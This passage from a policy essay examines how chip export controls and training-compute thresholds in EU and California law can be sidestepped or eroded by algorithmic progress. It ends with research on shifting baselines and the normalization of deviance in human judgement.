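The critics reply that the chips defeated the purpose of the rules. Patel and colleagues put "circumvent" in their title, and IFP describes Chinese firms as exploiting loopholes. Their strongest point is the number of chips, though IFP overstates it. IFP says the 1.3 million H20s are more than six times the size of Colossus, then the world's largest AI cluster. That is true by chip count, but by computing speed they equal about 194,000 H100s, or roughly one Colossus. That is still an enormous amount of computing power to sell under a control meant to keep China from accumulating it, and the H20s would be far more useful for inference than this comparison suggests.

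These complaints and Nvidia's defence can both be right, since a lawful product can still defeat the purpose of a law. For anyone drafting a limit, it is more useful to understand how the gap came about, which differs between the two rules.

The 2022 gap was mostly a drafting error. The H100 already existed when BIS wrote the rule, and Nvidia needed no new technology to make the H800. The H800 was legal because BIS had joined the rule's two conditions with an "and". BIS may also have overestimated how much slow links would hold the chip back, and DeepSeek later showed with its software how far good engineering could make up for them. But a chip with three times the limit on speed should not have been legal on any reading of what BIS wanted, and the agency corrected the mistake within about a year.

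The 2023 gap is harder to call an error. BIS said it was revising the limits to make sure they covered chips for training AI, and the H20 is a poor chip for training. In 2023, developers used inference mostly to answer users' questions. They now also use it to build and improve models, both to generate training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from the results. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 also give better answers when they use more computation on each one. Even IFP, which wanted the H20 banned, grants that the controls dated from a time when inference mattered much less to frontier development.

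That excuses the government's choice of measure in October 2023, but not its delay in revisiting it. Patel and colleagues reported the H20's advantage in November 2023, before the chip went into mass production. The government acted 17 months later, when IFP estimates China already had about a million H20s.

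## Which computation counts toward a training limit

An engineer can test a chip's speed without relying on its maker, but nobody can reliably work out how much computation went into a model by examining it. The figure comes from the developer's records and depends on which work the developer has to count. A company can therefore do part of the work in a form that does not count, and stay under a limit without building a weaker model.

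### One model, several totals

Developers train a language model in stages. Pre-training comes first and has usually taken most of the computation. In this stage, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on a smaller, more carefully chosen set. Reinforcement learning often follows, and all three stages change the model's weights.

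Other computation contributes less directly. An existing model can generate synthetic data, which is text for a new model to learn from. Developers call this distillation when the aim is to pass a large "teacher" model's abilities on to a smaller "student". They can also start a new model from the weights of an old one. A finished model also uses computation each time it answers a question.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a rule of thumb for many large language models, in which parameters are, roughly, the model's weights:

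training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. Suppose its developer then uses another 2 × 10^24 FLOP to refine it. Neither stage reaches the European limit of 10^25, but together they total 1.1 × 10^25. The legal presumption of systemic risk applies to the model only if the two stages are counted together.

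The Commission adds the computation from these stages together. It treats everything a provider does to a model after the main pre-training run starts, even after release, as the development of one model. This rule would have stopped Alder, the invented company that registered three training runs as separate products. California's SB 53 also adds the stages together, along with any "other material modifications", according to *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick. This model would still fall far below California's limit.

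Beyond that, the Commission goes into much more detail than California:

| Computation | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Later training by the same developer | Counts | Counts |
| Training the old weights that a new model starts from | Counts | Probably counts, as the original run |
| Writing private synthetic data, including discarded text | Counts | Not named |
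| Writing synthetic data that is public | Does not count | Not named |
| Training a teacher for distillation | Does not count | Not named |
| Testing the model for dangers | Does not count | Not named |
| Answering users | Not named | Not named |

The Commission bases its enforcement of the AI Act on its guidelines, though they do not bind companies and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Under the guidelines, providers should generally count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. Each operation counts equally, however many bits its numbers use, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic does not reduce the total.

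Excluding tests makes sense because a developer near the limit would otherwise have a reason to test less. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends that accounting standards not discourage responsible work of this kind. The Commission's approach only partly achieves this, because safety training changes the weights and therefore counts. A developer at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP would cross the limit by adding 2 × 10^23 FLOP of safety training.

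### When a second company does the refining

When a different company modifies the model, however, the Commission treats that company as the provider of the modified model only if, as a guide, the modification takes more than a third of the computation that went into the original. The Commission did not want everyone who fine-tunes a model to take on a developer's duties.

In the example, the second company's 2 × 10^24 FLOP is about 22% of the first company's 9 × 10^24, so the second company does not become a provider. The first company's total stays at 9 × 10^24 because other people's work counts toward it only if they did it on the company's behalf. The finished model took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, yet neither company has passed the limit. The Commission could still designate the model as a systemic risk, but it would first have to learn of it.

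If the refinement took more than 3 × 10^24, the second company would become the provider. It would then apparently have to count the computation used to produce the weights it started from, which would bring its total above 1.2 × 10^25.

The answer also depends on whether the second company can find out or estimate how much computation the original took. If it cannot, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. The Commission generally regards a language model as general-purpose above 10^23, and for an original without systemic risk the threshold is a third of that. A refinement of 2 × 10^24 is 60 times the threshold, so the same work now makes the company a provider. But the company still could not tell whether the original and the refinement together pass 10^25.

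Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, proposed a stricter test five months before the guidelines appeared. They were concerned with President Biden's executive order, since revoked, which left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted at all. They looked for the smallest amount of extra training that would reliably improve a model. In the scaling law they used, a model's prediction error is proportional to its training compute raised to the power −0.15. They judged that the error had to fall by 2% before anyone could be confident of a real gain, which requires

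0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original computation. That is an increase of 14.4%, which they rounded up to 15%. Under their proposal the 22% refinement would count. By the same formula, the Commission's extra third corresponds to a fall in error of about 4%.

Pistillo and Villalobos would also add together the compute used in successive modifications. The Commission refers only to "the modification" and gives no rule for a series of them. If three companies in turn each added 30% to the training compute of a model that started at 10^25 FLOP, the final version would have used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but no company would have exceeded the one-third threshold.

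A percentage rule of either size misses gains in narrow skills. Prediction error is an average over all kinds of text, but Pistillo and Villalobos show that some models' scores on particular tasks, such as mathematics, rose noticeably after fine-tuning with less than 10% of the original computation. If lawmakers worry about one skill, such as breaking into computer networks, a small amount of specialised training could matter far more than its share of the total computation suggests. Counting every modification would hardly work either, because Pistillo and Villalobos found more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models on one website.

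### Distillation and reused models

The Commission's treatment of distillation leaves a wider gap, because a student model's total includes the computation used to generate its training data but not the computation used to train the teacher. Suppose a teacher with 300 billion parameters was trained on 30 trillion tokens, which took 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP. It generates one trillion of the 15 trillion tokens used to train the 100-billion-parameter model. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six. The student's training therefore takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP and generating the data adds 6 × 10^23, for a total of 9.6 × 10^24, just under the limit.

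The rule on discarded text can change this result. If the teacher generates ten trillion tokens and the developer keeps the best tenth, generating the text takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP and the student's total rises to 1.5 × 10^25. The developer could bring the total back to 9 × 10^24 by publishing everything the teacher generated, because the Commission exempts public synthetic data. But few companies would want to give that text to their competitors.

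There is a sensible case for leaving the teacher model out of the count. If it were included, the developer of a tiny phone model would have to meet the full set of duties just because that model had learned from a very large one. A company that sells the teacher in Europe already has to meet those duties for the teacher itself.

The AI Act's treatment of a teacher model is unclear if the company never releases it. Pistillo and Villalobos call this an "incognito" model. The Act exempts models that a company uses for research and development before release, but the Commission regards internal use as a release if it is essential to a product for outsiders. A lawyer could therefore argue either that an unreleased teacher is exempt or that it counts as released. The Commission also lists distillation among the techniques a provider uses to develop a single model, which would support treating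 teacher and student as one model.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose two remedies. One is to regulate any student whose teacher exceeded the limit. This would catch the hidden teacher's student, but also the phone model, and it would miss a student whose teacher was below the limit. The other is to lower the limit for students by as much as distillation reduces the computation needed, which they estimate is up to tenfold. The European limit for such models would then be 10^24.

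The tenfold figure looks too high for this purpose. It rests partly on student models about a tenth the size of their teachers, which were not necessarily as capable. Pistillo and Villalobos plot one set of experiments in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less computation. That is a factor of 2.5, which would justify a limit of about 4 × 10^24. They report larger savings for related methods in reinforcement learning, where new systems learned from already trained ones and matched them with a tenth of the work or less. The savings were smaller when the new system surpassed the old one, between twofold and fivefold in one study.

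Under an outright ban, the teacher model itself would be illegal, so an exemption for teacher models would matter mainly for those trained before the ban or in countries without one.

A developer can also enlarge an existing model with new, untrained parts and train the result, which Pistillo and Villalobos call model expansion. The Commission's rule on reused weights counts the computation that produced the old weights, which deals with a company that splits one large training run into two small ones. The rule does not adjust for expansion that takes less computation in total. Pistillo and Villalobos cite studies in which expansion took between 20% and 76% less computation than training the larger model from scratch, and they suggest a European limit of 5 × 10^24 for expanded models, or 2 × 10^24 to be cautious. Lowering the limit for this reason starts to correct for better training methods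 in general, which no rule about what computation to count can do.

### Computation spent on answers

The European total includes the computation a model uses to write text if a developer privately trains another model on that text, but not if a customer simply reads it. Ansari (2026) found in *Beyond Training* that the EU's limit, the revoked US order and British policy all do not count computation used for answering.

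Computation spent on answering can replace training, for example when a model makes many attempts at a problem and chooses the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that spending 100 to 1,000 times more computation on each answer can make up for about 100 times less training, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26. In most subjects the gains then level off, but in mathematics and coding they continue, and 100,000 to a million times more computation per answer can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training. These estimates draw on research from 2023, before companies released models trained to reason at length, so the ratios may be quite different now.

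One proposed remedy is to convert the extra computation used to produce answers into an equivalent amount of training and add it to the total. Its proposers acknowledge two difficulties. Such answers are expensive, so a company with many users might not find them worthwhile, and in mathematics and coding the rule could cover hundreds of much smaller models.

A more basic problem is that the customer often decides how long a model works on a question, so the developer could not calculate a total that includes this computation before training the model. Being able to calculate the total in advance was one of the main reasons for choosing training compute as a proxy. It seems better to exclude this computation from the training total and regulate heavy use separately, for example by requiring tests of the model at the highest setting that customers can buy.

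### Avoidance or ordinary thrift

No developer is publicly known to have deliberately kept a model under a training limit, as Nvidia kept the H20 under the chip limits. The closest thing to evidence of this is that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than California's limit of 10^26 operations to train. That claim comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, as California's total does.

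This is weak evidence of avoidance. Many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26, according to Kaplan, whom backslashN quotes, whereas a company dodging the limit would probably stop just below it. Anthropic also had little to gain. A commenter on the post thinks that its largest models probably did exceed 10^26. If so, California already required the company to publish its plans for managing catastrophic risk, and keeping one more model below the limit would have spared it little more than a report. Better methods and the cost of chips are enough to explain the low totals. A ban would give developers a much stronger motive to avoid the limit, so their behaviour under today's laws is a poor guide to what they would do under one.

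Looking for models bunched just below the limit would not settle the question either. European providers must notify the Commission when a model passes 10^25 FLOP, but those below the limit only have to track their own totals. A regulator therefore does not receive the figures that would reveal bunching. Outside estimates are a poor substitute, since Kaplan writes that those for Claude models have typically been too high.

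Companies have some leeway in estimating how much computation they used. Under one method the Commission accepts, they multiply the number of chips, the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Ten thousand H100s running for 30 days perform 9 × 10^24 FLOP at 35% of top speed, and just over 10^25 at 40%. The Commission accepts estimates that the provider honestly believes to be within 30% of the true figure. A company that used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could report 8.5 × 10^24 and be within that margin, though it would break the rules if it knew the figure was too low.

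Cloud providers' records offer a partial check. Providers already log the type of chip and the hours each customer uses, as Ansari notes, and this gives a ceiling on the computation a customer could have done. The records do not cover a company's own data centres or add up work it spreads across several providers. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, found that developers could exceed existing training limits by spreading work over many small sites that escape monitoring, and recommended limiting the memory of clusters as well as their computing power.

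The strongest evidence of a company's motive would come from inside the company. The Commission expects providers to estimate a model's total training computation before the main run begins. If a company planned a run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations and cut it to 9.8 × 10^24 after its lawyers read the plan, it would be fairly clear that the company wanted to stay below the 10^25 threshold. A cut that followed a chip shortage, or a test showing that more training no longer helped, would suggest that the company was saving resources.

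Where no such document exists, spending patterns could help. A company avoiding a limit will pay more for work that does not count than it would have paid for work that does, whereas a company trying to save money will try to reduce its total bill. For example, it would look suspicious if a developer used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to improve a teacher model when another 2 × 10^24 FLOP of fine-tuning would have given the student model the desired ability, unless the same teacher was later used to train several other students.

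This comparison requires a breakdown of the computation used for each model, including computation that the legal total excludes. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* makes a start by reporting how the company allocates its computation, but a regulator would need the same detail from developers that don't want to share it.

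## How a fixed compute limit comes to allow more capable models

Capability creep can weaken a limit on training compute even when every developer obeys it and counts every operation. It comes mainly from rising algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Suppose that the computation needed to reach any given capability falls by a factor g each year. After t years, a limit of T FLOP then allows a model that would originally have needed

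T × g^t

For the invented company Alder, g was 3, but one published estimate is about 6. At that rate, after two years a limit of 10^24 FLOP allows models as capable as those that needed 10^24 × 6² = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. A safety margin shrinks at the same rate. If lawmakers think models become dangerous at 10^25 FLOP and set the limit ten times lower, the margin is gone after log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months.

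### How fast efficiency grows

The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind and the research group Epoch AI. No single benchmark, or standard test of AI models, covers many years, because old benchmarks are too easy for new models and new ones are too hard for old models. Ho and colleagues therefore used 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks to fit a formula that puts every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty on one scale.

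They then had to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more computation, because developers usually increase both at once. They assumed that

C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute and b reflects the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models. Each family has four models of different sizes that Meta trained in the same way, so differences within a family should come from computation alone. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by about 0.297 a year. To get that gain from computation alone, a developer would have to multiply it by e^(0.297/0.168), which is about 6.

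The estimate depends heavily on k, which varies widely between model families. The rate is about fivefold a year using the first Llama models, fourfold using Llama 2 and twentyfold using Llama 3.1. With statistical error included, the estimates range from 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it. The true rate may also be higher than sixfold if the compute figures for the newest models in their data were too high, as Kaplan says public estimates for Claude have typically been.

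Other studies do not narrow the range much. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from 3 to 60. The choice makes a large difference to how long a limit lasts:

| Efficiency gain per year | What 10^24 FLOP achieves after two years, in FLOP at the start | Time to use up a tenfold margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 9 × 10^24 | 25 months |
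| 6× | 3.6 × 10^25 | 15 months |
| 20× | 4 × 10^26 | 9 months |
| 60× | 3.6 × 10^27 | 7 months |

The formula also assumes that g is the same at every scale and in every year, and neither is likely. Some improvements help large training runs far more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example in which a new design saves almost no compute at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. If many improvements work like this, they weaken a high limit faster than a low one.

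The pace has probably also picked up. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, although the index reflects extra computation as well as better methods. More recently, the independent evaluator METR found that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the past year and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, assuming that Anthropic also gave its researchers more computation for experiments. Whichever estimate is right, a rate measured on models from 2025 and earlier may well be too low for 2026.

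### Frontier models that are not "frontier models"

In California, this happened within fifteen months of SB 53's passage. Some of the Claude models that Kaplan places below 10^26 operations advanced the frontier, so a model could be among the best in the world without meeting the state's legal definition of a "frontier model". Kaplan attributes the low totals to rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

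A commenter on backslashN's post guesses that Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and that methods developed since then make training about three times as efficient. If both guesses are right, a developer using those methods could now train an equally capable model right at California's limit.

Since June, Anthropic has recommended a compute limit of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers, rather than 10^26, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, said that a limit of 10^26 could miss capable models, and that relying on that figure alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes it trains models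 more efficiently than they do.

At sixfold growth a year, cutting the limit tenfold makes up for about 15 months of progress. A cut in December 2026 would therefore roughly restore the strength California's limit had when the law passed. The new limit would then weaken in the same way.

### Computation after training

Training compute was a better guide to capability when the EU drafted its AI Act than it is now. Pre-training then accounted for 90–99% of training compute, and larger runs consistently produced stronger models, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now get much of their improvement from stages after pre-training, some of which the law does not count, and from the computation a model uses when it answers.

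Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem in 2% of attempts, and a quick test shows whether a solution works. If the model tries 100 times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The developer has done no further training, so the training compute counted under the law is unchanged. Repeated attempts help most where answers are easy to check, which helps explain why the gains are largest in mathematics and coding.

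Ansari identifies scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools, remember earlier work and carry out long tasks, as another source of capability. Engineers can improve it long after the training run that determined the model's legal status, and customers can write their own. Cheaper computation also helps. If the price of an answer halves, a customer can buy twice as many attempts for the same money. A model can therefore do more in its second year on the market than in its first, even if nobody has retrained it.

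A lower training limit does not directly address this. Barnett notes that dangerous results may still require so much computation per answer that only large clusters, which governments might already be monitoring, could produce them. But that protection weakens as computation gets cheaper, and it would not cover a task that takes only a hundred attempts.

### Why a fixed limit catches more models

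As the models below a fixed limit grow more capable, the number of models above it also grows. Companies spend more and chips improve, so training runs that only a few laboratories could once afford become routine. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its top speed, a 10^25 FLOP training run would cost about $14 million, which many companies far from the frontier could afford.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26, with more added each year than the year before. A limit that stayed at a tenth of the compute of the largest training run would cover only about 14 to 16 new models a year. The forecast dates from April 2025, and its figures for 10^26 may prove too high if other developers have economised on training as Anthropic has.

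David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, has led the opposition to a limit of 10^25 FLOP. In October 2026 he wrote that a bill drafted by Anthropic with this limit would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). The following month he said that leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, 100 times the proposed limit, and that the extra costs for smaller developers could give richer laboratories an advantage (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

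Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakened the comparison with leading models, because some Claude models that advanced the frontier used less than ten times the proposed limit. Sacks's argument about small companies is stronger. In 2028, a start-up might train an ordinary customer-service model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and have the same legal duties as a leading laboratory. A regulator supervising 300 models would also have less time for the few that could do serious damage. These are reasonable grounds for raising a limit, provided tests show that the newly exempt models are harmless.

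The number of models above the limit does not show whether a model at the limit is dangerous. If training efficiency grew sixfold a year, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2028 would match one that needed 3.6 × 10^26 in 2026. It might look ordinary only because the best models of 2028 were so much stronger. A law meant to cover only the leading models could then exempt it, but there might be more reason than ever to include it in a law meant to cover dangerous ones.

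Raising the limit also multiplies the effect of better methods. Suppose an authority triples the limit every year to keep up with spending, while efficiency grows sixfold a year. The most capable model it permits then improves each year as much as if its developer had used 18 times the computation with the old methods, or 324 times over two years.

### Falling limits, direct tests and filters

To keep permitted capability constant, an authority would have to divide the limit by g every year. With g at 6, a limit of 10^25 FLOP would fall to 1.7 × 10^24 after one year and 2.8 × 10^23 after two. About seven months later it would reach 10^23, the level above which the European Commission generally regards a language model as general-purpose. A limit meant for the most powerful models would then cover nearly every general-purpose model.

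A schedule written into law also has to fix g in advance. If legislators assume 6 and the true rate is 20, then after two years the law permits models equivalent to ones trained with 11 times the computation they intended. If the true rate is 3, the limit after two years is a quarter of what it needs to be, and a ban would forbid harmless models.

Enforcement gets harder as the limit falls. Barnett argues that a training limit works only if models below it stay safe and if advanced training requires large clusters that governments can monitor. Lowering the limit can keep the permitted models safe, but it cannot stop dangerous training from becoming possible on smaller clusters. At the extreme, a single consumer graphics card might be enough, and governments could hardly monitor every card. Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, which is why some proposals for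 a ban would also restrict research on algorithms.

Testing capabilities directly removes the need to guess g. If a model can break into a protected network, it doesn't matter whether its developer used 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP. But the result depends on how many attempts and which tools the tester allows, and a model can be tested only once it exists. That is soon enough for a law that requires a safety report, but it may be too late for a ban because, as Barnett points out, a developer that deletes a dangerous model may be unable to prove that no copies survive. Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it, so a model that took 10,000 chips to train may run on a few.

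Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any later training. Better pretraining methods reduce the loss, so such a limit would account for them automatically, unlike a limit on computation. Kaplan objects mainly that the measure ignores reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan also warns that capping loss could push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which carries its own safety risks. Anthropic instead proposes combining tests of the finished model with measures of how well it can escape monitoring and how much AI contributes to building new systems.

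Regulators can still use computation to decide which models to test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends that exceeding a limit should trigger notification and evaluation, and that the results should help determine what precautions a developer must take. It also recommends that regulators update the limits and add other measures as the technology changes. Bommasani and colleagues go slightly further and want a way to replace the measure itself. When the limit is only a first filter, setting it low does less harm, because the developer of an ordinary model that exceeds it can have the model tested and avoid the heavier duties. This would meet much of Sacks's complaint if a start-up could afford the test.

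A filter still leaves the models below it unexamined, though they grow more capable every year. A regulator could test a sample of models just under the limit. If some of them had the abilities that worried lawmakers, the regulator would know the limit was too high, without relying on an estimate of g that could be anywhere between 1 and 50.

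## How people's judgement adjusts to gradual change

Someone has to notice that a limit has stopped serving its purpose before anyone can correct it. That becomes harder if the people who watch AI systems slowly change their idea of what is normal. A fisheries biologist and a sociologist have each described a way this can happen, and psychologists have since tested related effects on individuals.

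### A lost starting point and an accepted fault

In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of scientists in his field judged the decline of fish stocks against the stocks it had known at the start of its career. Stocks had shrunk by the time the next generation began work, and that generation took the smaller stocks as its baseline. Pauly called this mistake the shifting baseline syndrome.

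If a stock of 1,000 tonnes shrinks by 30% during each scientist's career, 343 tonnes are left after three successive careers. Each scientist has seen a loss of 30%, but the total loss is 66%. All three may have had the same view of how much loss is acceptable and differed only in the figure they started from.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the normalization of deviance from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, with seven people aboard, because rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. News coverage of the official inquiry concentrated on managers who had supposedly broken the rules. Vaughan at first believed they had, but she told Times Higher Education that the apparent violations proved "completely consistent with NASA rules". In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996),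 she argued that the disaster came from a mistake, not misconduct.

Before the Challenger disaster, shuttles had returned with damaged O-rings. Engineers reported the damage, reviewed the evidence and made repairs, which included adding a heat-resistant putty as an extra sealant. NASA then officially accepted the remaining risk, and the shuttle flew again. Because the shuttle kept returning, NASA came to see the fault as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. When engineers warned about low temperatures before Challenger's last launch, they didn't have enough data to persuade the managers.

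A run of safe flights is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions before it lost Challenger in 1986. If each flight had a 1 in 50 chance of destroying the shuttle, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still be 0.98^24, or about 62%.

The fisheries scientists Pauly described had lost track of how large fish stocks used to be, so better historical records would have helped them. NASA had its original design standard on file, along with an official reason for accepting each departure from it. It needed reviewers who would compare each new fault with that standard instead of with the last departure it had accepted.

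Vaughan's account is detailed, but it covers one case, and she studied it after the outcome was known. Organisations also accept many small faults that never hurt anyone, and we can't estimate from one disaster how often accepting small faults ends badly.

### When examples become rarer

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people keep a word's meaning fixed when examples of it become rare. Its seven experiments each had between 21 and 91 Harvard students. In the simplest, 21 students watched 1,000 dots appear one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and said whether each dot was blue. For about half the students, 50% of the dots came from the bluer half of the range throughout. For the others, that share fell to 6% by the 351st dot. This second group began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called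 not blue, while the first group did not.

Another experiment came closer to a regulator's work. Eighty-four students played members of a research ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals. For some of them, the share of proposals that other people had rated unethical fell from a third to about 4%. As the unethical proposals became rarer, these students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching. Similarly, students became more likely to see neutral faces as threatening once threatening faces were rare.

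Warning students that blue dots would become rarer did not prevent the drift. In an experiment with 91 students, Levari and colleagues also told some of them to keep their answers consistent, and offered some of those a chance to win $10 for doing so. The drift, measured by a statistical coefficient with no everyday unit, was about 22 with no instruction, 28 with the instruction alone, and 15 with the instruction and the prize. The prize seems to have helped somewhat, but the instruction on its own did not.

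In all of these cases, people became stricter as serious examples became rare. If a ban made dangerous AI systems rare, the same tendency would lead officials to judge milder ones dangerous.

The effect can also make people more lenient. When Levari and colleagues showed students few blue dots at first and many later, the students became less willing to call an ambiguous dot blue. This is closer to the usual worry about AI, which is that each powerful system may seem less alarming as such systems become more common every year. But only 22 students took part, and the experiments did not test whether people also become more lenient in judging faces or research proposals when serious cases become more common.

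Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that a larger body of research found that rarity has the opposite effect. Most of it concerns visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in a luggage scan. When targets are rare, people miss a larger share of them and become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target. One likely reason for the difference is that people in search experiments often learn whether each answer was right, but Levari's students did not. Officials who rarely hear what became of the systems they approved are in much the same position as those students.

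### Small steps and sudden jumps

The speed of the change made little difference to the students in Levari's experiment. The coefficient was 15.3 when blue dots became rare suddenly and 15.9 when they became rare gradually. This result does not support the common belief that people adjust to slow change and resist sudden change, though with only 37 students in three groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

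For years, the best-known experimental support for that belief came from *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009). Participants checked guesses about how much money was in photographed jars of pennies, each holding about $10. Half the participants saw ten accurate guesses, followed by a jump to about $14. The others saw the guesses rise by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. To approve a guess, participants had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the truth. They earned more by approving higher guesses, but risked a $5 fine if a random check caught them approving a bad one.

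In the first study, with 76 people, those who had seen the slow rise approved 52% of the $14 guesses, while those who had seen the jump approved 24%. The gap ran in the same direction in three further studies. In the last of these, 65 people earned money only for judging the guesses correctly, and the approval rates were 19% after the slow rise and 3% after the jump.

The result has not held up. In February 2025 Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors' page for *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* that he had taken part in a direct replication of one of the studies, which did not confirm the original. He no longer stands by the paper's claims. He also reported that Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he never had the raw data himself. Harvard Business School concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four other papers, according to *The Fraudulent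 Science of Success* (2025). She denies any wrongdoing.

The design would have made the results hard to interpret even if the numbers had held up. Participants in the sudden group saw ten jars with accurate guesses, which taught them what $10 in pennies looks like. Those in the gradual group saw only one before the guesses began to rise. In the second study, Gino and Bazerman asked people to estimate the money themselves, and the gradual group's average was $11.14, against $10.23 for the sudden group. Some people in the gradual group may have misjudged how much was in the jar rather than lowered their standards.

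*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that only about half of 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 replicated in new tests. Levari's experiments come from the same field and period, so they also deserve some caution, although seven experiments with the same basic result are stronger evidence than one.

Gino and Bazerman illustrated their argument with the tale of the frog that jumps out of boiling water but stays in slowly warming water until it dies. In reality, a healthy frog becomes restless as the water warms and jumps out if it can.

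### How soon unusual weather becomes ordinary

People's comments about the weather give some evidence of shifting baselines outside the laboratory. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and Lehner, 2019) examines when Americans mention the weather on Twitter. According to UC Davis, the researchers sampled 2.18 billion tweets with known locations, from March 2014 to November 2016. People posted more about the weather when the temperature was unusual for the place and time of year, but less if the same unusual temperatures came back year after year. The researchers estimated that people judge what is normal by the weather of roughly two to eight years earlier.

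A moving comparison of this kind can hide a very large change. Suppose that temperatures rise by 0.03°C a year and that people compare each year with the one five years before. The difference they notice is

0.03 × 5 = 0.15°C

and it stays at 0.15°C however long the warming continues. After 50 years, the real increase is 1.5°C. This is why Moore and colleagues, who applied their estimated baseline to climate projections, found that temperatures would hardly seem unusual at any point this century, despite large increases in absolute terms.

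People who stop mentioning the heat may still mind it. Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* explains that the researchers also examined the mood of tweets that weren't about the weather. Unusual heat and cold went with more negative posts, even after five to ten years of such temperatures, when people had largely stopped remarking on them. A regulator who took a lack of complaints to mean that a risk had become harmless could therefore be badly wrong. However, tweets show what people find worth mentioning, which is not the same as what they believe. Someone may know that summers have become hotter and see no reason to post about it again.

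The way a trend is presented also affects how large it seems. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, published by Springer Nature Communities, describes a 2025 study in which Grace Liu and colleagues compared two kinds of climate chart. Some participants saw a town's temperatures over the years, and others saw whether the town's lake had frozen each winter. The researchers generated both sets of data with equally strong trends. Participants who saw the lake record thought that climate change had affected the town more, and even that the temperature had changed more. The result was similar with records from real lakes.

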